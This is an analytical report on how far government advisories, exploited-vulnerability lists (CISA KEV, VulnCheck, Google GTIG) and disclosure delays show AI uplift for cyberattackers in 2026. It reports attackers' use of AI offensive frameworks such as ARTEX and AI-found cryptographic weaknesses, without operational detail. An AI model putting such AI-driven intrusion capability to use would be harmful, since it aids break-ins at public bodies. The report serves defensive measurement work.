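The number of alerts on an agency's website depends on how many problems its staff consider worth a notice and on what share of those notices they post there. An analyst sees only the resulting count, which changes when the agency changes its posting policy, even if the threats stay the same.

CISA nearly made such a change in May 2025, when it announced that it would stop listing routine updates, including additions to its exploited-vulnerability list, on its alerts page and would distribute them by email and social media instead. It paused the plan a day later, after complaints from security professionals. If the policy had been in force in late November 2026, the page would have listed only two of the ten alerts described above. A chart of the page would have shown an 80% drop while CISA was responding to a wave of AI-assisted break-ins.

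A smaller change did take effect in January 2023, when CISA stopped updating its advisories on flaws in Siemens industrial equipment. It still publishes the first advisory but refers readers to Siemens for updates. This distorts a count of advisories only if the count includes revisions.

Changes in vocabulary can also make advisories harder to track over time. US agencies now write "super intelligence", or SI, instead of "artificial intelligence". Skinner (2026), in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*, attributes the switch to an executive order from the Trump administration. An analyst who searches US alerts only for "AI" or "artificial intelligence" will miss some of the most relevant ones and could wrongly conclude that the agencies had lost interest.

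Analysts can correct for some of these breaks by sorting old notices by type and counting only the types that the agency posted both before and after the change, or by treating the two periods as separate series. Either approach requires someone to read the notices, and their text is usually more informative than the count.

### General warnings about AI-enabled attacks

An agency's leaders decide when to issue a general warning, and they have no fixed threshold for doing so. Their reasons can include a run of incidents, a request from partner agencies or a political initiative, so a count of such warnings mostly measures official concern. Three US warnings issued within a week in late 2026 rest on quite different amounts of evidence.

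The most informative advisory is CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026). An agentic offensive framework is a tool, such as ARTEX, in which AI agents automate stages of an attack. CISA wrote that it had "observed and responded to numerous incidents" involving such tools at federal civilian agencies, state and local governments, and operators of critical infrastructure. This is first-hand evidence, but CISA did not say how many incidents there were. *CISA responding to 'numerous' AI attacks on federal, state agencies* (Greig, 2026) reports that a spokesperson declined to say how many federal agencies the attacks had affected.

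CISA also wrote that the tools let attackers move faster and hit more organisations, but that attackers still use the same techniques and target the same vulnerabilities. It gave no figures for the increase in speed or scale, but Greig mentions that incident response firms told Reuters they had seen between 30% and 100% more breaches over the past month than a year earlier. Those firms see the break-ins directly, although their figures don't isolate AI's contribution.

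Monthly counts can depend on whether an analyst uses the web or email archive. CISA's website dates the alert 30 November, but subscribers received it by email on 1 December.

The FBI launched Countershift, a campaign to help organisations defend themselves, on 30 November and will run it until 1 March. Caputo (2026), in *New FBI program targets AI cyberattacks*, lists its six areas of work, which include stopping automated break-ins, protecting the passwords and keys built into software, and keeping services running during an attack. An official told Caputo that the campaign draws on lessons from the FBI's investigations, but the public material contains little evidence from them. Otto (2026), in *FBI’s Countershift cyber campaign focuses on thwarting attackers’ use of AI tools*, reports that the head of the FBI's cyber division again cited attackers who gained privileged access in under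 three hours, and that the FBI didn't say in the announcement how common this was. The launch is evidence of the FBI's priorities, but it adds almost nothing to what the bureau had published two weeks earlier.

The FBI's public announcement of 5 December, *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), draws its technical details from the bureau's own investigations and from reports it received. It lists about a hundred internet addresses linked to attacks and describes scripts found on attackers' servers, including some for trying common passwords against many accounts. Defenders can check these details against their own logs. Skinner notes that the FBI did not name the targeted agencies or the groups responsible.

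Other countries published similar warnings around the same time. Otto (2026), in *AI hacking frameworks are speeding up cyberattacks*, mentions alerts from Switzerland, Italy and Germany, and CISA refers readers to Canadian and British ones. Some of these agencies probably saw separate attacks, which would make their warnings partly independent, but they also read and cite each other. The "under three hours" figure appears in the FBI's ARTEX alert, in the Countershift video and, according to Greig, in an account by Canadian officials of incidents they had handled. It is unclear from the published texts whether these are three sets of intrusions or one set described three times.

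### The cryptography warnings of December 2026

In the first days of December, several governments urged organisations to replace some of the cryptography that protects the internet. All of these warnings trace back to two AI companies, so they are not strong outside support for what AI developers say about their models.

On 2 December, the National Security Agency (NSA), CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director said in a joint statement that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some cryptographic systems in current use, but that these discoveries did "not present an immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, *Feds*, 2026). The same day, the NSA told operators of the government's most sensitive networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers.

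The NSA's own notice was more alarming than the joint statement. According to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026), the NSA called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information, and Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two. Both could be true if the danger is some years away, but the agencies released too little detail for outsiders to judge. The NSA also told operators to remove several encryption methods that it does not approve for government use, but did not say that anyone had weakened them.

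Readers struggled to work out what had happened. Anthropic had just published research on attacking lattice cryptography, a family of methods that includes some of the new post-quantum standards, and Matishak and Martin could not tell whether the agencies meant that work. In *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, experts told Geller (2026) that there was no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption. A cryptographer told Paoletto (2026), in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*, that such a warning from the NSA was "quite rare".

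On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI explained in a joint statement that the warning of 2 December referred to weaknesses their researchers had found while testing unreleased models, not to the lattice research. Researchers at each company had found the weaknesses separately, and the companies had reported these findings to the US government. The companies did not name an algorithm, and The Rupture Brief reports that they will not publish their methods or the exact dates of discovery.

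CISA's alert on agentic attacks was independent of the developers, since CISA was responding to break-ins. The developers did influence the cryptography warnings of 2 December, including their timing. Anthropic and OpenAI describe "close consultation on what to disclose and when".

The Record reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026) that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had confirmed the discovery as new, valid and relevant to algorithms now in use. The agency did not make the discovery itself but learned of it from the US government. It saw no immediate threat.

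A forecaster can be more confident that the weaknesses exist because a government agency confirmed them. Its cryptographers would have had a good chance of noticing if the companies had made a mistake or exaggerated, and the agency would have had little reason to vouch for such a result. But the confirmation does not show how hard the weaknesses are to find without the companies' models. If British cryptographers had found the same weaknesses before hearing of them, that would have been evidence that other states could find them too, and that people could do it without these models. The AI contribution would then have looked smaller.

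Two companies separately found weaknesses, which is the nearest thing to independent discovery. If both found the same ones, the ability is probably not peculiar to one model, and other developers may soon have it. The companies haven't said whether their findings overlap. They have also restricted access to the research (Ma, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027*), so outside researchers can't compare the findings.

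Counting the documents would greatly overstate the evidence. Besides the two US notices, *Governments, Tech Giants Urge Faster Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (Kovacs, 2026) reports calls for faster migration from British and Australian agencies. Eight technology companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, published a statement of support. The companies' own joint statement brings the total to six documents, but as evidence for a forecast they amount to the disclosures of two companies and at least one outside check of them.

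The agencies' urgency is also weaker evidence than it looks, because they already wanted organisations to migrate. In June President Trump had signed an order that set deadlines of 2030 and 2031 for the most important systems. The companies' plans are perhaps stronger evidence. Both moved their switch to post-quantum cryptography from several years away to the first half of 2027. Doing so is expensive and disruptive, and they would have had less reason to do it if they thought the weaknesses were trivial.

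None of these documents describes an attack, so the episode is evidence about what AI models can do, not about how attackers have used them. It also doesn't appear in patch bulletins yet, because vendors can't announce a fix for a weakness in an unnamed algorithm.

### When one advisory is strong evidence

CISA's alert on agentic attacks is much stronger evidence of uplift than a notice that adds a single flaw to the exploited-vulnerability list, though each adds one to a count of CISA's alerts. CISA handled the incidents itself, named five of the tools and said what kinds of organisation the attackers had hit. Some of those organisations were federal agencies that CISA is supposed to help protect, so it had no obvious reason to exaggerate. If attackers had found AI tools useless, CISA would almost certainly not have written this alert, but it would still have published most of the other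 nine alerts it issued that fortnight.

The content of an advisory is strong evidence when the agency saw the events itself, would have published without a developer's prompting, and describes AI's role in enough detail that others could contradict it. CISA's alert meets the first two conditions well and the third only in part. It establishes that attackers used AI tools successfully enough to cause incidents at US government bodies, but not how much worse they would have done without them. CISA would need to publish how many incidents there were in total, how many involved these tools, and how the AI-assisted intrusions differed from the rest to establish that.

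CISA says that AI tools target the same vulnerabilities as before. In the ARTEX alert, the FBI describes attackers who got in through leaked credentials, administrator passwords left in a website's code, and web services with no login check. Many such weaknesses are mistakes in one organisation's own systems and never receive a CVE. Attackers with AI could therefore break into many more organisations this way without adding any entries to lists of exploited vulnerabilities.

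## Lists of exploited vulnerabilities

Lists of exploited vulnerabilities come closer than CVE counts or most advisories to recording what attackers do. Forecasters mostly cite three sources: CISA KEV, VulnCheck KEV, and a dataset that Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG) keeps on the attacks it tracks. All three grew in 2026, but their totals differ widely because the organisations behind them see different attacks and apply different rules.

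### What gets onto CISA's list

CISA created its list in November 2021 to tell federal agencies what to patch. It did so through *BOD 22-01*, a binding operational directive that civilian federal agencies must follow. The directive normally gave agencies two weeks to fix each listed flaw, or six months if the CVE identifier dated from before 2021. A list can guide patching well without being a complete record of exploitation.

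CISA adds a flaw to its list if it meets three conditions: it has a CVE identifier, there is reliable evidence of exploitation in the wild, and there is a clear action for agencies to take. That action is usually installing the vendor's update, but it can also be removing a product the vendor no longer supports.

CISA's *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities* counts unsuccessful attempts as exploitation, including those against systems that turn out not to be vulnerable. It also counts attacks on honeypots, which are decoy machines set up to attract attackers. An entry on the list therefore doesn't prove that anyone suffered a break-in. Scanning the internet for vulnerable machines and publishing code that demonstrates an attack don't count as exploitation.

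Most of the evidence comes from security vendors, researchers and partner agencies, who meet with CISA's staff to discuss it. The staff also search public reports every day and pay for threat-intelligence feeds. They trust a vendor's own advisory, but they check the original sources behind news stories and other companies' press releases. If they have doubts, they leave the flaw off the list until they have better evidence.

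CISA also adds old flaws, and it cautions that an addition doesn't mean it is seeing attacks now. Patch Day Alert's *CISA KEV* reports that five of the seven flaws added on 20 May 2026 dated from 2008 to 2010. According to 0dayNews' *CISA KEV additions by month*, CISA added 226 flaws in March 2022, more than in all of 2023 or all of 2024. CISA was presumably still filling a new list with older cases, so a forecaster would have been wrong to read that month's total as a wave of attacks.

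In runZero's *From two weeks to three days*, Tod Beardsley, who used to run the list at CISA, says staff also had to confirm that an incident mattered to federal interests. Those interests were broad, including state and local governments, critical infrastructure and allied countries, but a flaw in a niche plugin for small businesses' websites could easily fall outside them.

### What changed in June 2026

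On 10 June, CISA (2026) announced a new directive, which revoked BOD 22-01. Under CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026), an agency's deadline now depends on four factors: whether the flaw is on the list, whether the vulnerable machine is reachable from the internet, whether an attacker could automate the whole exploit, and whether the attacker would gain total or only partial control.

According to Tenable's *CISA BOD 26-04* (2026), agencies have three days to fix a listed flaw that gives an attacker total control, and they must check whether someone has already broken in. Most other listed flaws have a 14-day deadline. An unlisted flaw can also get a three-day deadline if the machine is exposed, the exploit can run automatically and the attacker gains total control.

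CISA's directive on prioritizing security updates could raise or lower the number of additions to its list of exploited vulnerabilities. CISA can now get some dangerous flaws patched quickly without evidence of exploitation, so it has less need to list borderline cases. Its staff might also become more selective because listing a flaw can set off a lot of urgent work. Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk* describes guidance under which agencies start assessing a new entry within two hours and, in the worst cases, produce a forensic report within three days. But CISA issued the directive partly because it expected AI to shorten the time between a patch and an attack, and people who expect more exploitation may look harder for it.

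CISA kept adding old flaws after the change. ComplianceHub.Wiki (2026) describes a batch of six from August that included flaws from 2015 and 2019. Two of the six had three-day deadlines, and the other four had two-week deadlines.

### VulnCheck's list and Google's dataset

VulnCheck KEV is much larger than CISA's list because VulnCheck collects evidence from many more places. Garrity counts 79 organisations that were the first to report exploitation of at least one flaw in the first half of 2026, including CISA, which was first for 19. VulnCheck offers its list free but sells related intelligence, so it has a commercial interest in showing that CISA's list is incomplete.

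*Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026), from Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG), has the smallest of the three datasets. It covers January 2025 to August 2026, and according to Greig, its totals include flaws that were both disclosed and exploited within that period. Google develops AI models, so this dataset is less independent of AI developers than the other two, although its figures come from tracking attackers and not from testing Google's models.

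The CISA totals below come from KBY Technologies' *CISA KEV 2026* (2026), which counted the entries in CISA's file. VulnCheck's total for 2025 appears in longform.social (2026) and matches the sum of the figures in one of Garrity's charts.

| | CISA KEV | VulnCheck KEV | GTIG dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it counts | Flaws with a CVE, reliable evidence of exploitation and a clear remedy | Flaws of any age with newly found evidence of exploitation | Flaws disclosed and exploited within the period |
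| Where the evidence comes from | Vendors, researchers, partner governments, paid feeds, CISA's own incident work | Dozens of outside reporters and VulnCheck's decoy machines | Attacks that GTIG tracks |
| 2025 | 245 (224 by 27 November) | 884 | 127 |
| 2026 | 324 by 27 November | 495 in January to June | 141 in January to August |
| Monthly average, 2025 | 20 | 74 | 11 |
| Monthly average, 2026 | 30 | 83 | 18 |

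The 2026 figures cover different months, which makes the growth rates look more different than they are. CISA added 146 flaws in the first half of 2026, 11% more than in the first half of 2025. VulnCheck added 495, 10% more than in the preceding six months. That implies about 434 for the first half of 2025 and growth of about 14% over the year. The two lists therefore show fairly similar growth for that half-year.

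GTIG's monthly average for January to August was about two-thirds higher than its average for 2025, while CISA's was about a quarter higher.

### Why Google finds 0.23% and VulnCheck 1.4%

*The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (Markovic, 2026) reports that GTIG observed exploitation of 0.23% of the flaws disclosed in 2026. VulnCheck's figure for the first half of the year is 1.4%, about six times as high.

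Much of the gap comes from old flaws. VulnCheck divides the number of flaws newly known to be exploited, whatever their age, by the number of CVEs published in the same six months. A flaw from 2019 that attackers first used in 2026 adds to the numerator but not the denominator. The 1.4% therefore doesn't mean that attackers exploited 1.4% of the CVEs published in those months. GTIG's figure comes closer to measuring that share, because it leaves out flaws disclosed before the period.

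The full version of Garrity's report breaks the 495 flaws down by age, which allows a rough correction. If 495 is 1.4% of published CVEs, the total is about 35,000. Of the 495 flaws, 148 had been public for more than a year when evidence of their exploitation appeared. Excluding them leaves 347, or 1.0% of the total. A stricter count, limited to the 191 with evidence of exploitation before publication or within a month after it, gives 0.5%. The share of new CVEs that VulnCheck knew to be exploited probably lies between these two figures.

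That is still two to four times GTIG's share. The rest of the gap probably comes mostly from differences in coverage, since VulnCheck combines reports from dozens of organisations while GTIG counts what its own analysts track.

VulnCheck's statements about 2025 contain the same ambiguity. The 884 exploited flaws it counted equal 1.8% of the roughly 48,000 CVEs published that year, but its chief technology officer, Jacob Baines, said attackers had exploited barely 1% of the flaws disclosed in 2025. Both figures can be correct, since many of the 884 were disclosed before 2025.

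Either percentage also falls when the number of CVEs rises, even if attackers' behavior doesn't change. Hinton reports that Talos found a 105% rise in published CVEs in a year, while additions to CISA KEV rose 37%. The exploited share fell by about a third, although attackers exploited more flaws. The number of exploited flaws is more useful than the share for forecasts about attackers.

### What the lists leave out

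VulnCheck's honeypots are real machines running vulnerable software. In the first half of 2026, attackers used 61 of the 495 newly listed flaws against them. CISA had added 12 of those 61 to its own list when Garrity wrote. CISA may not have seen VulnCheck's evidence for the other 49, or may not have been convinced by it. Some of the 49 may have had no remedy, and others may have been in products that matter little to federal interests. The type of evidence can't explain their absence, because CISA accepts attacks on honeypots as evidence.

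The 12 out of 61 figure is good evidence about one kind of attack, mostly against software that faces the internet, but it doesn't show that CISA misses 80% of all exploitation. Decoys attract attackers who try the same exploit on every machine they can reach. An attacker who uses a flaw in a phone to spy on one journalist never touches a decoy, and CISA may well hear about that case from the phone's maker.

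BetaNews' *KEV catalog missing 88 percent of exploits* covers a study by the security company Miggo, which found exploits for 572 flaws in open-source software and reported that 88% of flaws with exploits were not in CISA KEV. This more dramatic figure deserves less weight because CISA deliberately excludes flaws that have exploits but have not been used in attacks.

The requirement for a CVE leaves a larger gap in coverage. Markovic notes that companies running cloud services often fix flaws on their own servers without requesting an identifier. If attackers exploit such a flaw before it is fixed, CISA's rules keep it off the list however good the evidence is. VulnCheck can sometimes avoid this problem because it is a CNA, and it had published the CVE records for 34 of its 495 exploited flaws. This improves coverage, but it also means VulnCheck's list can grow because the company assigns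 more identifiers.

CISA can meet the requirement for a remedy by telling agencies to remove an abandoned product. The requirement therefore mostly excludes flaws for which the vendor has not yet offered an update or other clear advice.

WordPress, the software behind many websites, shows how much a list can depend on who reports to it. The number of exploited CVEs rose markedly from 2024, and Garrity links this to three companies that had begun assigning far more CVEs to WordPress plugins. Two of them, Patchstack and Wordfence, first reported 90 of the 495 exploited flaws in the first half of 2026. Content management systems, the category that includes WordPress, made up a third of VulnCheck's additions. If Patchstack closed its reporting programme, VulnCheck's total could fall noticeably even if attacks on websites continued at the same rate.

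Better detection can also make a list grow faster with no change in attackers' behaviour. If attackers exploit 1,000 flaws in each of two years, and defenders notice 50% of them in the first year and 60% in the second, the number added to the list rises by 20%, from 500 to 600. More decoys, more reporters and better analysis tools would all increase the share that defenders notice, and AI may be improving some of those tools.

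### Estimating what nobody has listed

Biologists have a method for estimating how many fish live in a lake. They catch some, mark them and release them, and later make a second catch. If a tenth of the second catch carries marks, then the first catch was probably about a tenth of all the fish. The method, called capture-recapture, also works with two lists of exploited flaws:

Estimated total = (flaws on list A × flaws on list B) ÷ flaws on both

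The 61 flaws from VulnCheck's decoys and the 146 that CISA added to its list in the first half of 2026 have 12 in common. This gives an estimate of 61 × 146 ÷ 12, or about 742 exploited flaws. VulnCheck had listed 495, so public evidence had apparently surfaced for about two-thirds of them.

An overlap of 12 is small, so chance alone makes the estimate very uncertain. A standard correction for small samples lowers it to about 700, with a 95% interval from roughly 390 to 1,010. The lists also differ slightly in what they cover, because some of the flaws CISA added had been known for years to be exploited. If 36 of the 146 were such flaws, excluding them would lower the uncorrected estimate to 559.

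A worse problem is that the method assumes a flaw's presence on one list doesn't affect its chance of being on the other. Some flaws are much easier to notice than others, so they are more likely to be on both lists. Suppose attackers use 200 flaws widely and another 800 against only a few victims each. If each list includes half of the widely used flaws and 5% of the others, each contains 140 flaws, and about 52 are on both. The formula then gives an estimate of 377 flaws in total, when the true number is 1,000.

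The opposite error occurs when the two lists cover different targets. In a hypothetical case, 500 exploited flaws are in servers and 500 are in phones and browsers. The decoys catch 60 of the server flaws and none of the others, while an agency lists 50 server flaws and 100 of the others. About six flaws are on both lists, so the formula gives 1,500, although the true number is again 1,000.

Both problems affect the real lists. CISA buys feeds that include honeypot detections, and a widely exploited flaw is likely to end up on every list, so the estimate of 742 could be far too low. But CISA also lists many flaws in Windows, phones and browsers that internet-facing honeypots would rarely detect, so the estimate could also be far too high. Nobody knows which effect is larger.

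Using VulnCheck's entire list instead of the decoys would make the estimate worse. VulnCheck treats a CISA listing as evidence of exploitation, so nearly all of CISA's flaws are on both lists. The formula would then give a total close to 495, which would imply that almost nothing was missing.

The overlap is more useful for tracking CISA's coverage over time. If VulnCheck kept the same decoys running and the share of flaws seen there that CISA also listed rose from 20% to 40%, CISA might be adding more flaws over that period only because it was catching more of the same attacks.

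### The rise in CISA's additions from August 2026

CISA's list grew at an ordinary pace until the end of July 2026 and much faster afterwards. KBY Technologies and 0dayNews report the same monthly counts from January to October. For November, 0dayNews reports 39 additions and KBY reports 42, because 0dayNews counted slightly earlier.

| Period | Added in 2025 | Added in 2026 | 2026 rate per 30 days |
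|---|---|---|---|
| January to March | 73 | 71 | 24 |
| April to July | 79 | 101 | 25 |
| August to 27 November | 72 | 152 | 38 |

The rate of additions barely changed in the four months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April. September had 43 additions, the most in any month of 2025 or 2026.

If CISA had added flaws at a constant rate all year, the 119 days from 1 August to 27 November would contain 36% of the year's 324 additions, or about 116. The actual number was 152. If the additions were independent events, the standard deviation would be about 9, which puts the actual number 4.1 standard deviations above the expected one. A gap that large would occur by chance about once in 25,000 times.

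That test overstates the significance of the gap because CISA often adds flaws in batches, including ten on 25 November. From 2023 to 2025, the variance of the monthly counts was about twice what it would be if CISA had added each flaw independently. Allowing for this raises the standard deviation to about 12 and shrinks the gap to 2.9 standard deviations. Chance would produce a gap that large about once in 280 times.

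Another problem is that August is the starting point only because the numbers rose then. Eleven months can be split in ten places, and allowing for all ten raises the probability to at most about 4%. Comparing the whole period with the same months of 2025 avoids this choice. The difference between 324 and 224 is about three standard deviations after the same allowance for batches. Chance is an unlikely explanation, but the evidence is much weaker than the first calculation suggests.

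Old flaws don't explain the growth over 2025 either. Additions with a CVE number from 2023 or earlier fell from 50 to 42, while newer ones rose from 174 to 282. Cisco accounts for some of the growth, with 22 additions compared with 7 a year earlier, but additions excluding Cisco's still rose by 39%.

CISA's own practices are harder to rule out. The number of vendors with at least one addition rose from 92 to 123. KBY takes this to mean that attackers are exploiting a wider range of products, but the number would also rise if CISA had begun to accept reports about a wider range. Anyone can suggest a flaw through an online form, according to SecPod's *CISA KEV*, so more suggestions could also lead to more additions. The new directive took effect in June and gave agencies about 60 days to adapt their processes. That deadline fell in early August, just as additions began to rise, though this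 could be a coincidence. CISA's file doesn't record who reported each case of exploitation or when the attacks began, so outsiders can't easily check these explanations.

Attackers may also have had more newly published flaws to choose from, since 231 of the 324 additions carry a 2026 identifier. If AI helped defenders find many of those flaws, it would have contributed to the rise without making attackers more capable.

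Attackers' use of AI could also have contributed. The delay after April is consistent with criminals needing a few months to get good models and learn to use them. But attackers who hit more organisations through the same vulnerabilities, as in CISA's alert on agentic attacks, would add few entries to the list.

CISA marked 28 of the 2026 additions as used in ransomware attacks, compared with 29 of the 2025 additions. CISA often learns about ransomware use only after it has listed a flaw. 0dayNews' *KEV Change Log* shows that on 23 November 2026 CISA changed the mark on a flaw with a 2024 identifier from "unknown" to "known". The 2025 additions have had a year longer to collect such marks, so the comparison understates ransomware use in the 2026 additions relative to those from 2025. An analyst who wants to repeat any of these counts will need a dated copy of CISA's file, because CISA edits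 entries in place.

### Zero-days and high-risk flaws in Google's data

GTIG's dataset isn't subject to CISA's listing rules, so it offers a partial check on whether the rise comes from CISA's practices. It ends in August, the first month of the faster growth. Mascellino (2026), in *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says*, reports that zero-days jumped to 22 that month. This suggests that attackers changed their behaviour in August, but one month is little evidence, and both organisations may have learned of some of the same attacks from the same vendors.

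Over the longer period, zero-days rose only modestly, from an average of 8 a month in 2025 to 11 a month in January to August 2026. August accounts for about half of that increase, since the average for January to July was about 9.5. The 2025 average is consistent with Google Threat Intelligence Group's count of 90 zero-days that year.

Exploited n-days increased more than exploited zero-days. GTIG's monthly average for all exploited flaws rose from 10.5 in 2025 to 18 in 2026. Subtracting the zero-days leaves about 2.5 n-days a month in 2025 and 7 in 2026. GTIG suggests that AI may be helping attackers turn patches into working exploits faster, but its totals don't show which tools attackers used.

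The clearest change is in the severity of the exploited flaws. GTIG recorded exploitation of 28 flaws that it rates "high risk" in 2025 and 75 in the first eight months of 2026, so the monthly rate quadrupled. These flaws appear to be included in the totals of 127 and 141. If they are, the rate for all other exploited flaws stayed at 8.25 a month (99 in twelve months, then 66 in eight), and high-risk flaws account for all of the growth in GTIG's dataset.

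These are GTIG's own ratings, not CVSS scores. Kelli Vanderlee, an analyst at GTIG, told Greig that a high-risk flaw has a notable, direct effect on security, presents no major obstacle to attackers, and can usually be exploited reliably and on a wide scale. Attackers would want such flaws with or without AI. Woollacott (2026), in *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw*, reports that high-risk disclosures rose from 131 in January to 350 in August. GTIG attributes the rise to a wider range of affected vendors and to vendors disclosing many flaws at once.

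Microsoft's monthly releases give some idea of whether attackers were finding the same flaws as defenders. Talos counted 975 flaws in the September release and 1,415 in October, compared with about 100 a month before June. Attackers had already exploited three of the September flaws and one of the October flaws. If attackers had been searching Windows with models as good as the defenders' and using what they found, more of those 2,390 flaws should have been exploited before Microsoft fixed them, unless the attackers hid their attacks very well.

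## Delays between capability and record

Some flaws that attackers used in 2026 will not appear on any list until 2027 or later. A forecaster who checks the lists too soon after a model's release can mistake this delay for a lack of attacks. The delay has five parts, and only two of them have useful measurements.

### From finished model to list entry

| Delay | Best available measurement |
|---|---|
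| Model completion to attacker access | None |
| Attacker access to first use | None |
| First use to detection | Median of 14 days for all intrusions, 122 days for espionage |
| Detection to public report | None, only individual cases |
| Public report to entry in CISA KEV | 1 to 31 days in eight cases, with a median of 5.5 |

The wait for access varies so much between models that an average would be of little use. There is no wait if the developer releases the model to everyone as soon as training ends. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview, so most attackers had to wait for another developer to release an equally capable model. Selected defenders could start using Mythos Preview much earlier. VulnCheck quotes Mozilla as saying it had applied an early version to its Firefox browser.

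Attackers who have access still need to learn what the model can do and build tools around it. Nobody has measured how long this takes, and the AI-assisted zero-day exploit that Google uncovered is a single case, so it doesn't give a range. Writing an exploit by hand used to take weeks, with a median of 22 days across the 207 exploits from 2002 to 2016 examined in *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon, 2017), a RAND study. That work may now go much faster. *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, 2026) reports that Google and its incident-response firm Mandiant found an AI framework that exploited patched flaws with no human input.

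Most figures on detection come from Mandiant's investigations. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) gives a median "dwell time", the number of days an intruder spends in a network before anyone notices, of 14 days for 2025. According to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*, organisations that discovered the intruder themselves took about nine days, while those told by outsiders took 25. SecurityWeek puts the 2015 median at 146 days, so defenders have become much faster.

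Intrusions for espionage are harder to detect. Those that involved BRICKSTORM, a backdoor for network equipment and similar devices, lasted 393 days on average. Many organisations keep their logs for only 90 days, so by the time they find such an intruder, they often can't work out how the intruder got in. If nobody can identify the flaw the intruder used, it isn't added to an exploited-vulnerability list.

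Dwell time is an imperfect stand-in for the delay that matters here. It describes one victim, but a flaw becomes known as soon as any victim identifies it. If each of 20 victims has an independent 10% chance of noticing an attack within three days, there is an 88% chance that at least one will do so. Attacking many targets at once therefore leads to earlier discovery. Dwell time also excludes intrusions that nobody has found yet.

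Two older studies show how long a flaw can stay hidden when the people who know about it are careful. In *Before We Knew It*, Bilge and Dumitraş (2012) searched records from 11 million computers and found 18 flaws that attackers had used before they became public, for an average of 312 days. The exploits in Ablon's study stayed secret for an average of 6.9 years, which includes any time when their owners weren't using them to attack anyone. Neither study offers much evidence about criminals who use AI to attack as many machines as they can.

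Whoever detects an attack may publish the details the same day, wait for a patch or never mention it. *A review of zero-day in-the-wild exploits in 2023* (Stone and Sadowski, 2024) counted 97 zero-days for that year. Two years later, *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) put the 2023 total at 100. Late reports probably explain most of the increase, although Google may also have reclassified some cases. The FBI issued its alert about ARTEX roughly three months after the malicious use it described began.

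The last step, from confirmed exploitation to listing by CISA, is often short. *Exploited Before CISA KEV* (Netzer, 2026) reports that the security company Nucleus reviewed the 122 flaws CISA added to its KEV list between October 2025 and March 2026 and found earlier confirmed exploitation for eight of them. The longest gap was 31 days, for a flaw in the code-hosting program Gogs.

CISA probably lags behind other reporters more often than this suggests. It added 146 flaws in the first half of 2026, but Garrity lists it as the first to report exploitation of only 19. For most of the others, someone else had published evidence earlier or on the same day.

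A vulnerability exploited in a criminal campaign against many victims could plausibly reach CISA's list about a month after its first use. One used in careful espionage can take more than a year. Attackers also need time to get a model and start using it, which adds to the total delay.

### Two VulnCheck figures that seem to conflict

Garrity compared the flaws VulnCheck added to its list in the first half of 2026 with those it added in 2025. The median time from CVE publication to evidence of exploitation fell from 120 days to 80, which suggests attackers got faster. But the share of flaws with evidence of exploitation on or before publication day also fell, from 28.93% to 23.43%, which suggests the opposite.

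The counts behind these figures show how both can be true:

| Time from publication to evidence of exploitation | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| On or before publication day | 256 (29%) | 116 (23%) |
| 1 to 31 days | 80 (9%) | 75 (15%) |
| 32 to 365 days | 228 (26%) | 156 (32%) |
| More than a year | 320 (36%) | 148 (30%) |
| Total | 884 | 495 |

Both the fastest and the slowest groups shrank as a share of the total. The median delay fell because VulnCheck added relatively fewer flaws that were more than a year old. The share exploited by the end of the first month hardly changed, at 38% in 2025 and 39% in 2026.

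Within that first month, exploitation shifted from before publication to after it. VulnCheck added 75 flaws to the 1-to-31-day group in half a year, compared with an average of 40 per half-year in 2025. AI tools that turn patches into exploits would have this effect, but so would earlier publication of CVE records. If a record comes out a few days sooner, a flaw that would have been counted as exploited before publication can be counted as exploited after it.

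Chance may also have contributed to the fall in the median. Sampling error alone gives the 2026 median a range of about 55 to 110 days, by a rough calculation from the table.

Garrity's most useful measure of speed groups flaws by when their CVEs were published and counts how many had evidence of exploitation within 31 days. Each group covers half a year, and the count was 196 for 2024, 194 for 2025 and roughly 200 for the first half of 2026. Nearly every flaw had the same amount of time, and the counts show no surge in early exploitation up to June, even though CVE publications were 45% higher than in the previous six months.

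### How a surge in CVEs lowers the median

The median delay can fall when more CVEs come out, even if attackers work at the same speed as before. Suppose 20,000 CVEs appear every half-year, and attackers exploit 1% of them within 60 days and another 1% after two to four years. Each half-year, an exploited-vulnerability list gains 200 fast cases from the newest CVEs and 200 slow cases from old ones, so fast cases make up 50% of the additions.

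If publications then rise by 45%, to 29,000, the newest CVEs produce 290 fast cases. There are still 200 slow cases, because those come from earlier years with fewer CVEs. The fast share is now 290 out of 490, or 59%.

If the fast cases are spread evenly over their 60 days, the median delay is now about 51 days. Before the surge, it was between 60 days and two years. The effect fades after two to four years, when slow cases from the larger group of CVEs start to appear.

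The surge explains only part of the fall in VulnCheck's median. The number of flaws exploited within a month stayed nearly flat, but it should also have risen by about 45% if the surge were the whole explanation. VulnCheck may also have spent less time cataloguing old cases in 2026, which would lower the median.

The choice of flaws can affect the measured delay even more than the growth in CVEs does. In *The vulnerability that gets you is eight months old*, Heaton (2026) found a median of 242 days from publication to listing for 1,732 flaws on CISA's list. Rapid7 (2026) gives a median of 5.0 days for 2025, down from 8.5 the year before. Heaton's figure includes the many old flaws that CISA loaded when its list was new, while Rapid7 looked at newly disclosed flaws with high CVSS scores.

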